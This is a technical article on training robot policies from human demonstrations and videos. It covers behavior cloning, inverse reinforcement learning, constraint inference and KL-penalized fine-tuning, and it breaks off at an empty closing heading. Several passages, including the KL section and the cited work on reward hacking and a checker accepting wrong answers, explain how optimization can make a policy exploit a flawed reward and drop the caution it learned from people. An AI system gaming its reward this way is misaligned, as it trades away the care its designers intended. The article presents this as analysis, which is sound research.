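# Human demonstrations and human videos as behavioral and reward priors for robot policies

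## How robots learn from people, and what a prior is

Engineers now train many general-purpose robots on recordings of people. Some recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer logs the robot's observations and actions. Others are videos of people doing ordinary tasks with their own hands. Engineers can use either kind to train a policy, the learned function that turns a robot's camera images, sensor readings and instruction into actions. The people in the recordings also slow down with a full cup and keep clear of bystanders, usually without being told to, and a policy may learn some of this behavior along with the task.

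A sensible person carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop and someone seated, would hold the mug level, move slowly and keep well away from the laptop. A robot arm might do the same even though no programmer wrote any code about laptops. It could have learned this from the web text and images used to train its model, from the movements of people who demonstrated the task, or from a score it was trained to increase. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) used a similar task in *Masked IRL*, in which an arm delivered a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. They listed five things a user might care about: the mug's tilt, and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each can attract, repel or not matter, which gives 242 different preferences.

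### The training stages

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, divides training into three stages: pretraining, supervised training on demonstrations, and reinforcement learning.

Most current systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model pretrained on web images and text and then learn to output robot actions. Pretraining gives the model general knowledge, so it can probably answer a question about what coffee does to a keyboard. *Physical AI* cautions that this knowledge does not automatically produce reliable manipulation. Developers therefore add growing amounts of recorded physical activity. The company Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated data, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026), whose *Vision-Language-Action Models* surveys 89 works. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 used 20,000 hours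 of egocentric video, which is filmed from the viewpoint of the person wearing the camera, usually with their hands in view.

Human video must be converted before a robot policy can learn from it. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* that it lacks the commands a robot could execute and the joint and gripper positions that a robot's own log would hold. They sort the workarounds into four families. Some methods compress the change between two frames into a short code that stands in for an action. Others train the model to predict future frames, track points and objects across the image, or reconstruct the hand's position in three dimensions. The policy never receives the information that the conversion drops. For example, a short code may record that a mug moved left but not how gently it moved. Feng and colleagues leave open whether such codes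 can represent complex manipulation with many-jointed hands.

The second stage is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. A demonstration is one recording of a task from start to finish. Large developers now tend to use behavior cloning twice, first across many robots and tasks as part of pretraining and then on the target task alone.

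The third stage is reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning. The policy acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes training on demonstrations and then with RL as standard practice. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), for example, describes a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL in simulation, with rewards for task success.

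Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, took a VLA through all the stages on real robots. They pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each target task, and let it practice while a teleoperator sometimes took over to correct it. They also used reward information in pretraining, so the stages overlap a little. On some of the hardest tasks, the practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

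Their reward subtracts 1 point for each step, plus a large constant if the run ends in failure. A successful run of 1,000 steps therefore scores 200 points higher than one of 1,200 steps. In their evaluation, spilling the coffee counted as a critical mistake that ruled out success, so the reward discourages spills to the extent that the training labels follow the same rule. A detour around a bystander loses points because it adds steps, but passing close to the bystander carries no penalty unless a rater marks the run as a failure for it. *Physical AI* recommends an objective for physical robots with a separate safety penalty alongside terms for success, progress and energy. That penalty would help with the laptop only if somebody had decided to include distance from laptops in it.

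### What cloning optimizes, and how its errors grow

Behavior cloning minimizes the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_t$ is the action the demonstrator took, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Most current policies predict a short run of future actions at once, so $a_t$ becomes a sequence, but the principle is the same.

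This formula doesn't include the consequences of an action. Two policies that give the recorded action the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the rest of its probability on motions toward the laptop and the other on motions away from it. A policy trained with this loss can learn care only to the extent that careful people moved differently from careless ones.

The sum also covers only situations that demonstrators encountered, and a robot in use will encounter others. If the arm tips the mug a few degrees further than any demonstrator did, the camera image differs slightly from everything in the training data, so the next action is a bit worse and the image after that differs even more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of this problem. A policy that errs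 with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits would make $T\epsilon$ expected errors over $T$ steps if it stayed in those situations. But the expected number can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$, because one early error may leave the policy in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of errors could be as high as 10 instead of 0.1.

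That result fits discrete choices best. Robot motions are continuous, and the worst case for continuous actions is far worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof covers smooth policies that always give the same action in the same state, or that add noise that does not depend on the state. In the paper's simulations, plain cloning drifted badly. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, drifted less, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. Many current VLAs use techniques of this kind, so the exponential case is probably not typical.

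Another of their results is that plain cloning works much better when the expert's trajectories are well spread out over possible states. This is a problem for cloning caution, because a careful demonstrator stays within a narrow range of states. Someone who never lets the mug tip leaves no recording of how to rescue a tipping mug, so the policy is least reliable in the states where care matters most.

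Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). In each round, the robot runs its learned policy, an expert says what to do in the states it reaches, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. The teleoperator corrections that Amin and colleagues collected derive from this idea. They found corrections useful against large mistakes, but much less useful for subtle qualities such as overall speed. The right pace for carrying a cup seems to be one of these subtle qualities.

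### Behavioral priors and reward priors

In statistics, a prior is what a model assumes before new data is taken into account. In robot learning, it is what human data provides before training starts to optimize a reward, and this can be either a prior for behavior or a quite different one for the reward itself.

A behavioral prior is a tendency toward certain actions. If demonstrators slowed down near people, the cloned policy gives slow motions near people a high probability, and RL starts from that policy. The starting point matters because RL can only strengthen actions that the policy sometimes takes. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* shows that ordinary cloning can fail to cover the actions the demonstrator took. For example, a wide detour that appears in two of fifty recordings could drop out of the policy before RL could strengthen it.

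The tendency also need not last. Developers can help preserve it with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, or they can deliberately drop the prior. Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*. They used a demonstration-trained VLA to guide a new policy early in RL, then switched the guide off permanently once rewards were clearly rising. On several tasks this cut the practice needed by more than half. While it was on, the guide influenced only the direction of each movement and left its size to RL. Because the size of a movement per control step determines its speed, the guide could not directly pass on anything it had learned about carrying things slowly. This design is sensible for a method meant to speed up learning,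 and it shows that a prior can be very useful for finishing tasks while passing on almost nothing about pace.

A reward prior is a scoring function learned from human data, which later training tries to maximize. Some researchers learn the score from demonstrations, as Hwang and colleagues do, and others from human video. In the mug example, a learned score might fall as the arm nears the laptop. The score keeps influencing the policy for as long as training continues, unlike a prior that only provides a starting point. But if the score overrates some odd motion, RL will produce more of that motion. *Physical AI* raises this problem for the vision-language models that developers use to judge robots' progress. Reward priors therefore tend to fail by misjudging situations that training leads the policy into, rather than by losing influence as behavioral priors tend to do.

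### The embodiment gap

Both kinds of prior have to transfer from a human body to a robot's. The embodiment gap is the set of differences in body, sensing and viewpoint between a person and a robot. For example, a human hand has five fingers and skin that can feel a mug begin to slip, while many robot arms end in two flat jaws. *ART* (2026) measured one part of the gap using a prior, learned from human hands, about where to grasp objects. When the prior was applied unchanged to a two-jaw gripper, 58.3% of 480 physical trials succeeded. A version adapted to the gripper had a success rate of 86.5%. Adaptation evidently recovers a good deal of performance, at least as measured by success rate. That rate does not measure how gently the gripper held objects, and video does not show force.

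Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, use the term more broadly, for the distance between any reusable model or dataset and its execution on a particular robot. They note that a different number of fingers can change the grasp and the contact it needs, even when the goal is still "lift the cup". They sorted 21 groups of methods by where most of the work remained on a new robot. None fell into the category for safety and recovery, and they take this as a sign that stopping safely and resuming after a failure is not yet a central research target.

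A robot that copies human speed exactly could move too slowly or too fast, because the careful way to do something depends on who is doing it. A person carrying a full mug slows down partly because human arms wobble. A steadier robot could go faster without spilling, while a heavy robot near someone's face might need to go slower than any person would.

### Caution, convention and norm

"Human care" runs together three things that call for different evidence.

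Caution is behavior that reduces the chance or severity of harm but takes more time or effort, such as carrying a full mug slowly. Whether it works depends on physics, so a robot that had never seen a person could in principle discover it, given enough practice and a penalty for spills. Slow carrying alone therefore does not prove that a robot learned caution from people.

A convention is a regularity people follow because others do. If everyone in a building keeps right in the corridor, a robot should keep right too, though keeping left would be just as safe if everyone did it. The robot can't learn which side to take by practicing alone, but it can learn this from recordings of people, provided they come from a place with the same custom.

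A norm is a standard for what ought or ought not to be done, whether or not people comply. One example is "Do not pass hot drinks over someone's head." If half the demonstrators do it anyway, a cloned policy will learn to do it about half the time, but the norm will not change. How often a behavior appears in the data can be evidence about a norm, but it does not determine what the norm is. What is required, what people usually do and what is safe often coincide, as when a traffic law requires drivers to keep to the side of the road they already use and driving on the other side is dangerous.

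### Two views of what carries over

The hopeful view is that people are automatically careful when they handle real cups near real people, so a policy that copies their movements well enough also copies their care, including the parts nobody could have written down. More and better data should then make the policy more careful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) provides some support for the premise about data, reporting that fine-tuning on human data helps more as the robot pretraining becomes more diverse. That improvement was in task performance, so it is not direct evidence that policies learn care.

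The sceptical view is that recordings contain movements that complete tasks, and that training keeps whatever predicts those movements or earns reward, but not the reasons for them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives an example similar to the one above. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but goes uncomfortably close to the laptop. The person cared about the laptop, but the demonstrations look the same as those of someone who did not.

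The two views predict different behavior when being careful takes extra time and the reward function doesn't reward it. For example, the robot might be holding the mug near a seated person, with a clear route that passes close to their elbow. On the hopeful view, the robot still slows down and gives the person room, while on the sceptical view it moves as fast and as close to them as it can without spilling.

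## What a demonstration can reveal about caution: the theory

A person who steers a full mug around a laptop has some reason to, but a recording shows only the movement. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to try to infer the reason. IRL searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high reward.

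Behavior cloning skips this step and can copy the detour without anyone knowing its purpose. The purpose matters once circumstances change, for example when the mug is empty or the robot's arm is steadier than the demonstrator's.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They identified its main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. For example, if the reward is always zero, every behavior is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it may not select the person's real reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes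 the reward as unidentifiable from demonstrations alone.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much stays open even with unlimited data. It depends on how the demonstrator chooses. If people always take the best action, recordings show which action is best but not by how much. IRL researchers often assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make small mistakes fairly often and expensive ones rarely:

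$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ is in situation $s$ compared with the best action, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks good actions. If researchers know $\beta$, they can infer how much better one action is than another from how often the person picks each.

Some ambiguity remains even then, including one kind that matters for caution. An action's expected reward affects behavior, but the way that reward is divided among the possible outcomes does not. Suppose that carrying the mug straight past the laptop causes a spill 1% of the time. A penalty of 100 per spill then has the same expected value as a penalty of 1 per pass, whether or not the mug spills, so the two rewards produce identical behavior. But suppose a steadier robot spills only once in 10,000 passes. Under the spill penalty, its expected penalty per pass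 falls to 0.01, so it can mostly ignore the risk. Under the flat penalty, it should keep away from the laptop as before. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new setting, the old data may leave the reward there essentially unconstrained. Their proof applies to rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as the spill penalty does.

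Recordings of an optimal demonstrator constrain the reward almost as little in situations the demonstrator never enters. If nobody ever tips the mug past 20 degrees, nearly any reward for a mug at 40 degrees fits the recordings, as long as it doesn't make tipping the mug that far worthwhile. These ambiguities do little harm when the robot works in the same setting as the demonstrator, because the demonstrated behavior is optimal there under the rewards that fit it.

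All these results assume that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They modeled a person as a reward and a "planner", which is the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behavior. With a suitable planner, any reward fits any behavior. The person who avoids the laptop may want to protect it and be competent, or may want to ruin it and consistently choose actions that fail to do so.

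Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the second story can't be ruled out as too complicated, if complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the story in a reasonable programming language. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code and leaves the behavior unchanged. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as one in which the person wants nothing and moves from fixed habit. Recording the person in more settings does not necessarily help.

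They concluded that the inference needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compared this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra premises. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

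Someone carrying coffee is probably not trying to spill it, but the intent behind other behavior is harder to infer. A teleoperator may approach a laptop slowly out of caution or because the controls lag. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality and doesn't model the lag will treat the slowness as something the person wanted.

### A full mug and an empty one

More modest questions are answerable once the assumptions are in place. Suppose that a demonstrator carries a full mug around a laptop, and consider two explanations. On the spill hypothesis, the person takes the detour to avoid a spill on the laptop. On the comfort hypothesis, that path simply suits the person's arm. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a recording $D$:

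$$\frac{P(\text{spill} \mid D)}{P(\text{comfort} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{spill})}{P(D \mid \text{comfort})} \times \frac{P(\text{spill})}{P(\text{comfort})}$$

If both hypotheses give the detour a probability of 0.9, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Odds that start at 1 to 1 are still 1 to 1 after a thousand recordings.

Then the same person carries an empty mug straight past the laptop. Under the spill hypothesis, the probability of this was 0.9, since an empty mug has nothing to spill. Under the comfort hypothesis, it was 0.1, since the detour should be just as comfortable as before. The odds therefore move from even to 9:1 in favor of the spill hypothesis. A second trip straight past the laptop with an empty mug would raise them to 81:1, if the two trips are independent.

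Even a very large dataset can therefore contain no evidence about why people move as they do. More varied demonstrations help if they include conditions under which the explanations predict different movements. Even the empty mug doesn't rule out every alternative. The person may have taken the detour because a full mug is heavy, which also predicts a straight path with an empty one. A mug full of dry sand would separate the effect of weight from that of spilling, but few people who collect robot data are likely to film such a demonstration.

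*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalizes learning across tasks. An agent acts for one person in a sequence of tasks, and whenever its behavior surprises the person, they demonstrate what it should have done. Skalse and colleagues likewise expect data from several environments to reduce ambiguity about the reward, because the same reward has to fit all of them.

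### Why the path hides how bad a spill would be

Suppose the empty mug has settled the matter, and the person does take the detour because of spills. The recording still doesn't show how much a spill matters. Let the detour cost $d$ in time and effort, let $p$ be the chance of a spill on the straight path, and let $C$ be the cost of a spill. A sensible person takes the detour whenever

$$pC > d$$

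With a 1% chance of a spill and a detour penalty of 0.5, a perfectly rational demonstrator takes the same detour for any spill penalty $C$ above 50. The path is the same whether $C$ is 100, which might represent a sticky keyboard, or 100,000, which might represent a scalded child.

In principle, the lapses of a noisily rational person can reveal how much they want to avoid a spill, because people should lapse less often when more is at stake. With $\beta = 1$ and two available paths, the chance of a lapse onto the straight path is $1/(1+e^{pC-d})$. A spill penalty of $C = 550$ gives about one lapse in 150 trips, and a penalty of 1,050 gives one in 22,000. About a thousand trips would usually be enough to distinguish these two penalties. But a penalty of 2,050 gives only one lapse in about 485 million trips, so no realistic dataset could distinguish it from a penalty of 100,000. The calculation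 also depends on knowing $\beta$, because a person who never lapses may dread a spill or may just be very consistent about everything.

### Carefulness as a signal of severity

Someone carrying a mug can respond to higher stakes without changing their route, by gripping it harder, watching it more closely or slowing down. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) adds signals of this carefulness to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which ordinarily has difficulty telling catastrophic outcomes, such as injuring someone, from merely undesirable ones. People become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible, and the paper found that the added signals allowed IRL to tell the two apart.

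A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose that a person chooses a level of care $c$, that each unit of care costs $k$ and halves the chance of a slip, and that a careless person would slip with probability $q$. If a slip costs $C$, the expected total cost is

$$kc + qC\,2^{-c}$$

which is lowest at

$$c^* = \log_2\!\left(\frac{qC\ln 2}{k}\right)$$

as long as that number is positive. Each doubling of the severity $C$ adds one unit of care. The keyboard and the scalded child, which differ by a factor of 1,000, produce identical paths but differ by about ten units of care.

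An algorithm can use this signal only if it can tell how careful the person was. Robot logs don't record this, so the algorithm would have to infer it from movement.

Even with better measurement, the formula also could not separate how severe an accident would be from how likely it is. Severity appears only in the product $qC$, so a likely small accident and an unlikely large one can call for the same care. A related University of Bristol thesis, *Catastrophic Events in Robotics and Climate* (2026), describes the expert's carefulness as varying with how likely the expert thinks a catastrophe is. A nervous novice carrying water might therefore look much like an experienced waiter carrying boiling soup.

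Speed is the most obvious place to look for care in a real recording. Neuroscientists have long studied the trade-off between speed and accuracy in human movement, and *Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning* (Oh, 2024) uses it to find risky places in teleoperated tasks. Oh trained a network to predict the demonstrator's speed in each situation, and used the inverse of that speed as a measure of how much precision the person thought was necessary. If someone moves at 20 centimeters per second in the open and 5 between two obstacles, this measure is four times as high between the obstacles.

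Oh then multiplied this number by the policy's uncertainty, measured by how much several separately trained networks disagreed about the next action. When the product passed a threshold, the robot handed control back to the person. The robot kept control in places where the demonstrator had slowed down but the networks agreed, and in open spaces where the networks disagreed only a little. The method made training significantly safer in tasks such as threading a ring with a real robot arm.

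Some methods deliberately disturb the robot during a demonstration so that the person has to correct it and the data includes recoveries. But a jolt in a narrow gap can cause the collision the person was trying to avoid, so Oh's method also makes the disturbances smaller where people slow down.

*Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks* (2024), a paper on the handover method, calls the measured quantity "demonstrator-perceived precision". The name fits because people slow down to thread a cheap plastic ring even though missing does no harm. Speed shows where a person found the movement demanding, but only sometimes how bad a failure would have been. Oh lists differences in risk sensitivity between demonstrators as an open problem. The approach also requires the robot to follow the person's hand directly, because otherwise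 the recorded speed may reflect the controls.

### Inferring prohibitions from unused shortcuts

Severity matters less if the person is following a rule, such as never carrying liquid over the laptop, because the rule excludes an option regardless of its value. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for inferring such rules, called constraints. Its central idea is that an available shortcut that nobody took is evidence of a prohibition.

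The method starts from a known reward, such as a preference for short routes, and a model of all the routes available. For a noisily rational person under a set of constraints $C$ (here a set of bans, no longer a cost), each permitted route $\xi$ has probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the route's reward and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. Banning an unused route makes $Z(C)$ smaller and every remaining route more probable. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without removing anything a demonstrator did.

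Suppose the mug can take two routes, a straight one with reward −1 and a detour with reward −2. With no ban, the probability of the detour is about 27%. A ban on the space above the laptop rules out the straight route and raises that probability to 100%. One recorded detour is thus 3.7 times as probable under the ban, and five recorded detours are about 700 times as probable. If the straight route were replaced by one with reward −6, the ban would make five recorded detours only about 1.1 times as probable. Demonstrations are therefore strong evidence of a ban only when the demonstrator would otherwise have been likely to take the banned route.

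Any ban on an unused route raises the probability of the demonstrations, so an unrestricted search would prohibit everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the most useful, and stopping when the improvement became small. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from their likelihood and step-by-step search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a penalty on the size of the constraint set. Researchers in this area generally assume that the reward is known because, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations. For example, a ban on the space above the laptop and a strongly negative reward for being there can produce the same behavior.

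Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They learned the ordinary reward from walks without the obstacle, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for forbidden ones. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear ones. A looser stopping rule could have caught more of the obstacle but risked more false alarms. In simulation, more demonstrations reduced the share of false alarms.

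The method also has the opposite weakness, because it can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A single recording of a mug passing over the laptop prevents the algorithm from learning to avoid that space, no matter how many other people went around. Scobee and Sastry suggested relaxing this requirement, and a method for large robot datasets would have to do so, because those datasets come from many teleoperators of varying skill and patience.

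### Why an act may be missing

Suppose a large set of teleoperation recordings never shows a hot drink passing over someone's head. The operators may have thought this was wrong, or it may never have been the quickest way to put the drink down. The control rig might not have let them raise the arm that high, or perhaps nobody was sitting near the robot in any of the recordings. The recordings look the same in each case, and a policy trained by behavior cloning has no examples of the act.

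Constraint inference can separate some of these explanations, but only if its model of the available options is right. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both what is prohibited and what is infeasible. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. The difference doesn't matter for predicting that car, but it does when someone transfers the inferred constraints to a car with a better engine, which may accelerate harder but still has to obey the speed limit. The same applies to a robot with a longer reach than the teleoperation rig. If engineers leave the rig's limits out of their model, the algorithm will wrongly attribute the effects of those limits to a rule about heads.

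The reverse error, missing a real prohibition, happens when the prohibited act wouldn't have helped the demonstrator anyway. Scobee and Sastry's simulated world prohibited a diagonal move up and to the left, while the goal lay to the right. The algorithm never found this prohibition because hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. Similarly, it would miss a rule against carrying hot drinks over people's heads if that route had always been the longer one. The missing rule would matter once somebody rearranged the chairs and made that route shorter.

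Choices that the demonstrators never faced are an even bigger problem, because no inference from the recordings can recover them. For example, operators who receive only sensible tasks never record a refusal. Safety researchers probe this gap with hazardous instructions.

Some recent methods disfavor behavior that is missing from the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a penalty that discourages reward functions that would make unobserved actions look optimal. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) also ranks undemonstrated behavior lower, but allows for uncertainty about whether it is unsafe, so that a robot in a probably unsafe state, such as one whose mug has started to tip, can still find a way back to safety.

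Other researchers change what they record. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) argues that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention to avoid dangerous situations, so it infers rewards from someone who is still learning. A learner who drifts toward the laptop and then corrects course provides a comparison between worse and better behavior that is missing from expert demonstrations.

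*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked people to show the robot what to avoid. Researchers shouldn't ask anyone to demonstrate getting hurt, so participants demonstrated states they considered nearly dangerous. For example, they moved their arms around a stationary robot arm holding a coffee cup, at distances that felt too close. The system learned a function that is positive for safe states and negative for nearly dangerous ones, and used it to block actions that would cross the boundary between them. On a real knife-cutting task, it completed 12.5% more than conventional methods and had no safety violations.

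These recordings label the unwanted states directly, so the algorithm does not have to guess why they are missing from ordinary demonstrations. The recordings do not show how bad it would be to cross the boundary. Yang and colleagues note that a user may mark a large distance as nearly dangerous even where little harm is likely, and their system follows that choice.

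## What a human prior can guarantee once a reward is optimized

Suppose behavior cloning has produced a robot that carries a full mug about as carefully as its demonstrators did. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from the cloned behavior. The effect of this penalty has an exact formula, so developers can calculate how much of that care the robot keeps under a given reward.

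### The penalty and its optimum

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the cloned policy produces a particular episode $\tau$, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, and let $p(\tau)$ be its probability under the new policy. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_\tau p(\tau) \ln \frac{p(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}$$

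The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the new policy always produces an episode that the old one produced 5% of the time, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats. If the old policy never produced that episode, the divergence is infinite.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this order penalizes the new policy only where it puts probability. The penalty is therefore large for taking up something people rarely did, but can be small for dropping something they often did. If half the demonstrators were gentle and half were rough, a policy could stop being gentle entirely and incur a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

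RL with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the episode's total reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, used an objective of this kind to control simulated bodies. It later became common in training language models, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves the penalty out.

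The best policy is easy to derive if the dynamics are deterministic, so that the same actions from the same start always produce the same episode. A policy can then give episodes any probabilities it likes. Consider the distribution

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting $p^*$ into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives

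$$J(p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this proof in one line. If the outcome also depends on chance, such as whether the mug slips, the policy can't control all of it. The same formula then applies to each action, with the expected future reward, minus future penalties, in place of $R$.

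*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the result as odds between two outcomes:

$$\frac{p^*(\tau_1)}{p^*(\tau_2)} = \frac{p_0(\tau_1)}{p_0(\tau_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two episodes that earn the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the human data. If one earns more, its odds relative to the other grow exponentially with the difference in reward.

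### A careful carrier and a hasty one

Suppose the cloned policy carries the mug carefully in 95% of episodes, taking 200 steps, and hastily in 5%, taking 150. Both ways always succeed. Success gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and there is no penalty for rough handling. A careful episode then has a discounted return of $0.99^{200} \approx 0.134$, and a hasty one $0.99^{150} \approx 0.221$.

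The difference of 0.087 multiplies the odds of haste by about 2.4 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 79 when $\beta = 0.02$.

| Penalty strength β | Hasty episodes at the optimum | Total divergence (nats) | Average divergence per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, before RL | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 81% | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 3.0 | 0.02 |

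At $\beta = 0.02$, the robot has gone from usually careful to usually hasty, but an engineer watching the average divergence per step would see only about 0.01 nats. The average is small because the total is the sum of the divergences at each step, and most of it can come from one decision. Once the robot has set off quickly, the cloned policy would probably keep moving quickly too, as the hasty demonstrators did, so continuing adds almost nothing to the penalty. If the robot becomes hasty on every trip, the total divergence is 3 nats whether the trip takes 150 steps or 15,000.

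This depends on haste being a consistent style in the human data. If the cloned policy sampled its pace independently at every step, with a 5% chance of moving fast each time, 150 fast steps in a row would incur a penalty of about 450 nats. But people mostly keep to one pace through a task, and a policy that observes its own speed can copy that consistency. If it does, the penalty is much weaker than its per-step form suggests.

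Removing hasty demonstrations helps only modestly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large the reward difference must be, relative to $\beta$, for one strategy to dominate. For haste to reach 90% in the mug example, $\beta$ must be below about 0.017. Cutting the hasty share of the data from 5% to 0.5% lowers this threshold only to about 0.012, because the prior enters the formula through a logarithm.

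A larger $\beta$ would protect the careful style, but it would also limit real improvements, such as a better grip that few demonstrators used. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties for deviating from a known safe policy and found that often no single penalty strength prevented the policy from exploiting a flawed reward without also blocking the improvements the reward's designers wanted.

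Changing the reward is more effective. If each hasty episode loses 0.1 for roughness, haste no longer increases the reward, and the share of hasty episodes at $\beta = 0.02$ drops to about 3%, below their share in the demonstrations.

Actual training may not reach the optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a network small enough to compute every probability exactly. The network answered 64 multiplication problems, and the checker also accepted certain wrong answers. The formula predicts that these wrong answers will keep their original share of all accepted answers, which averaged about 13%. After training without a KL penalty, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs, and a higher learning rate raised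 it by another 57 percentage points.

This happened because all the problems shared one set of parameters. Training on problems where the wrong answer was accepted pushed the network toward that answer everywhere, and training on problems where it was rejected pushed the other way. Robot policies also share parameters across tasks, so if rough motion earns more reward on most tasks, it could spread to one where gentle and rough handling earn the same reward. Li and colleagues also describe how ordinary training, even without shared parameters, makes the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors even more common. This could favor gentle handling if the policy starts out mostly gentle.

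### Why a copy of a person is a weaker anchor

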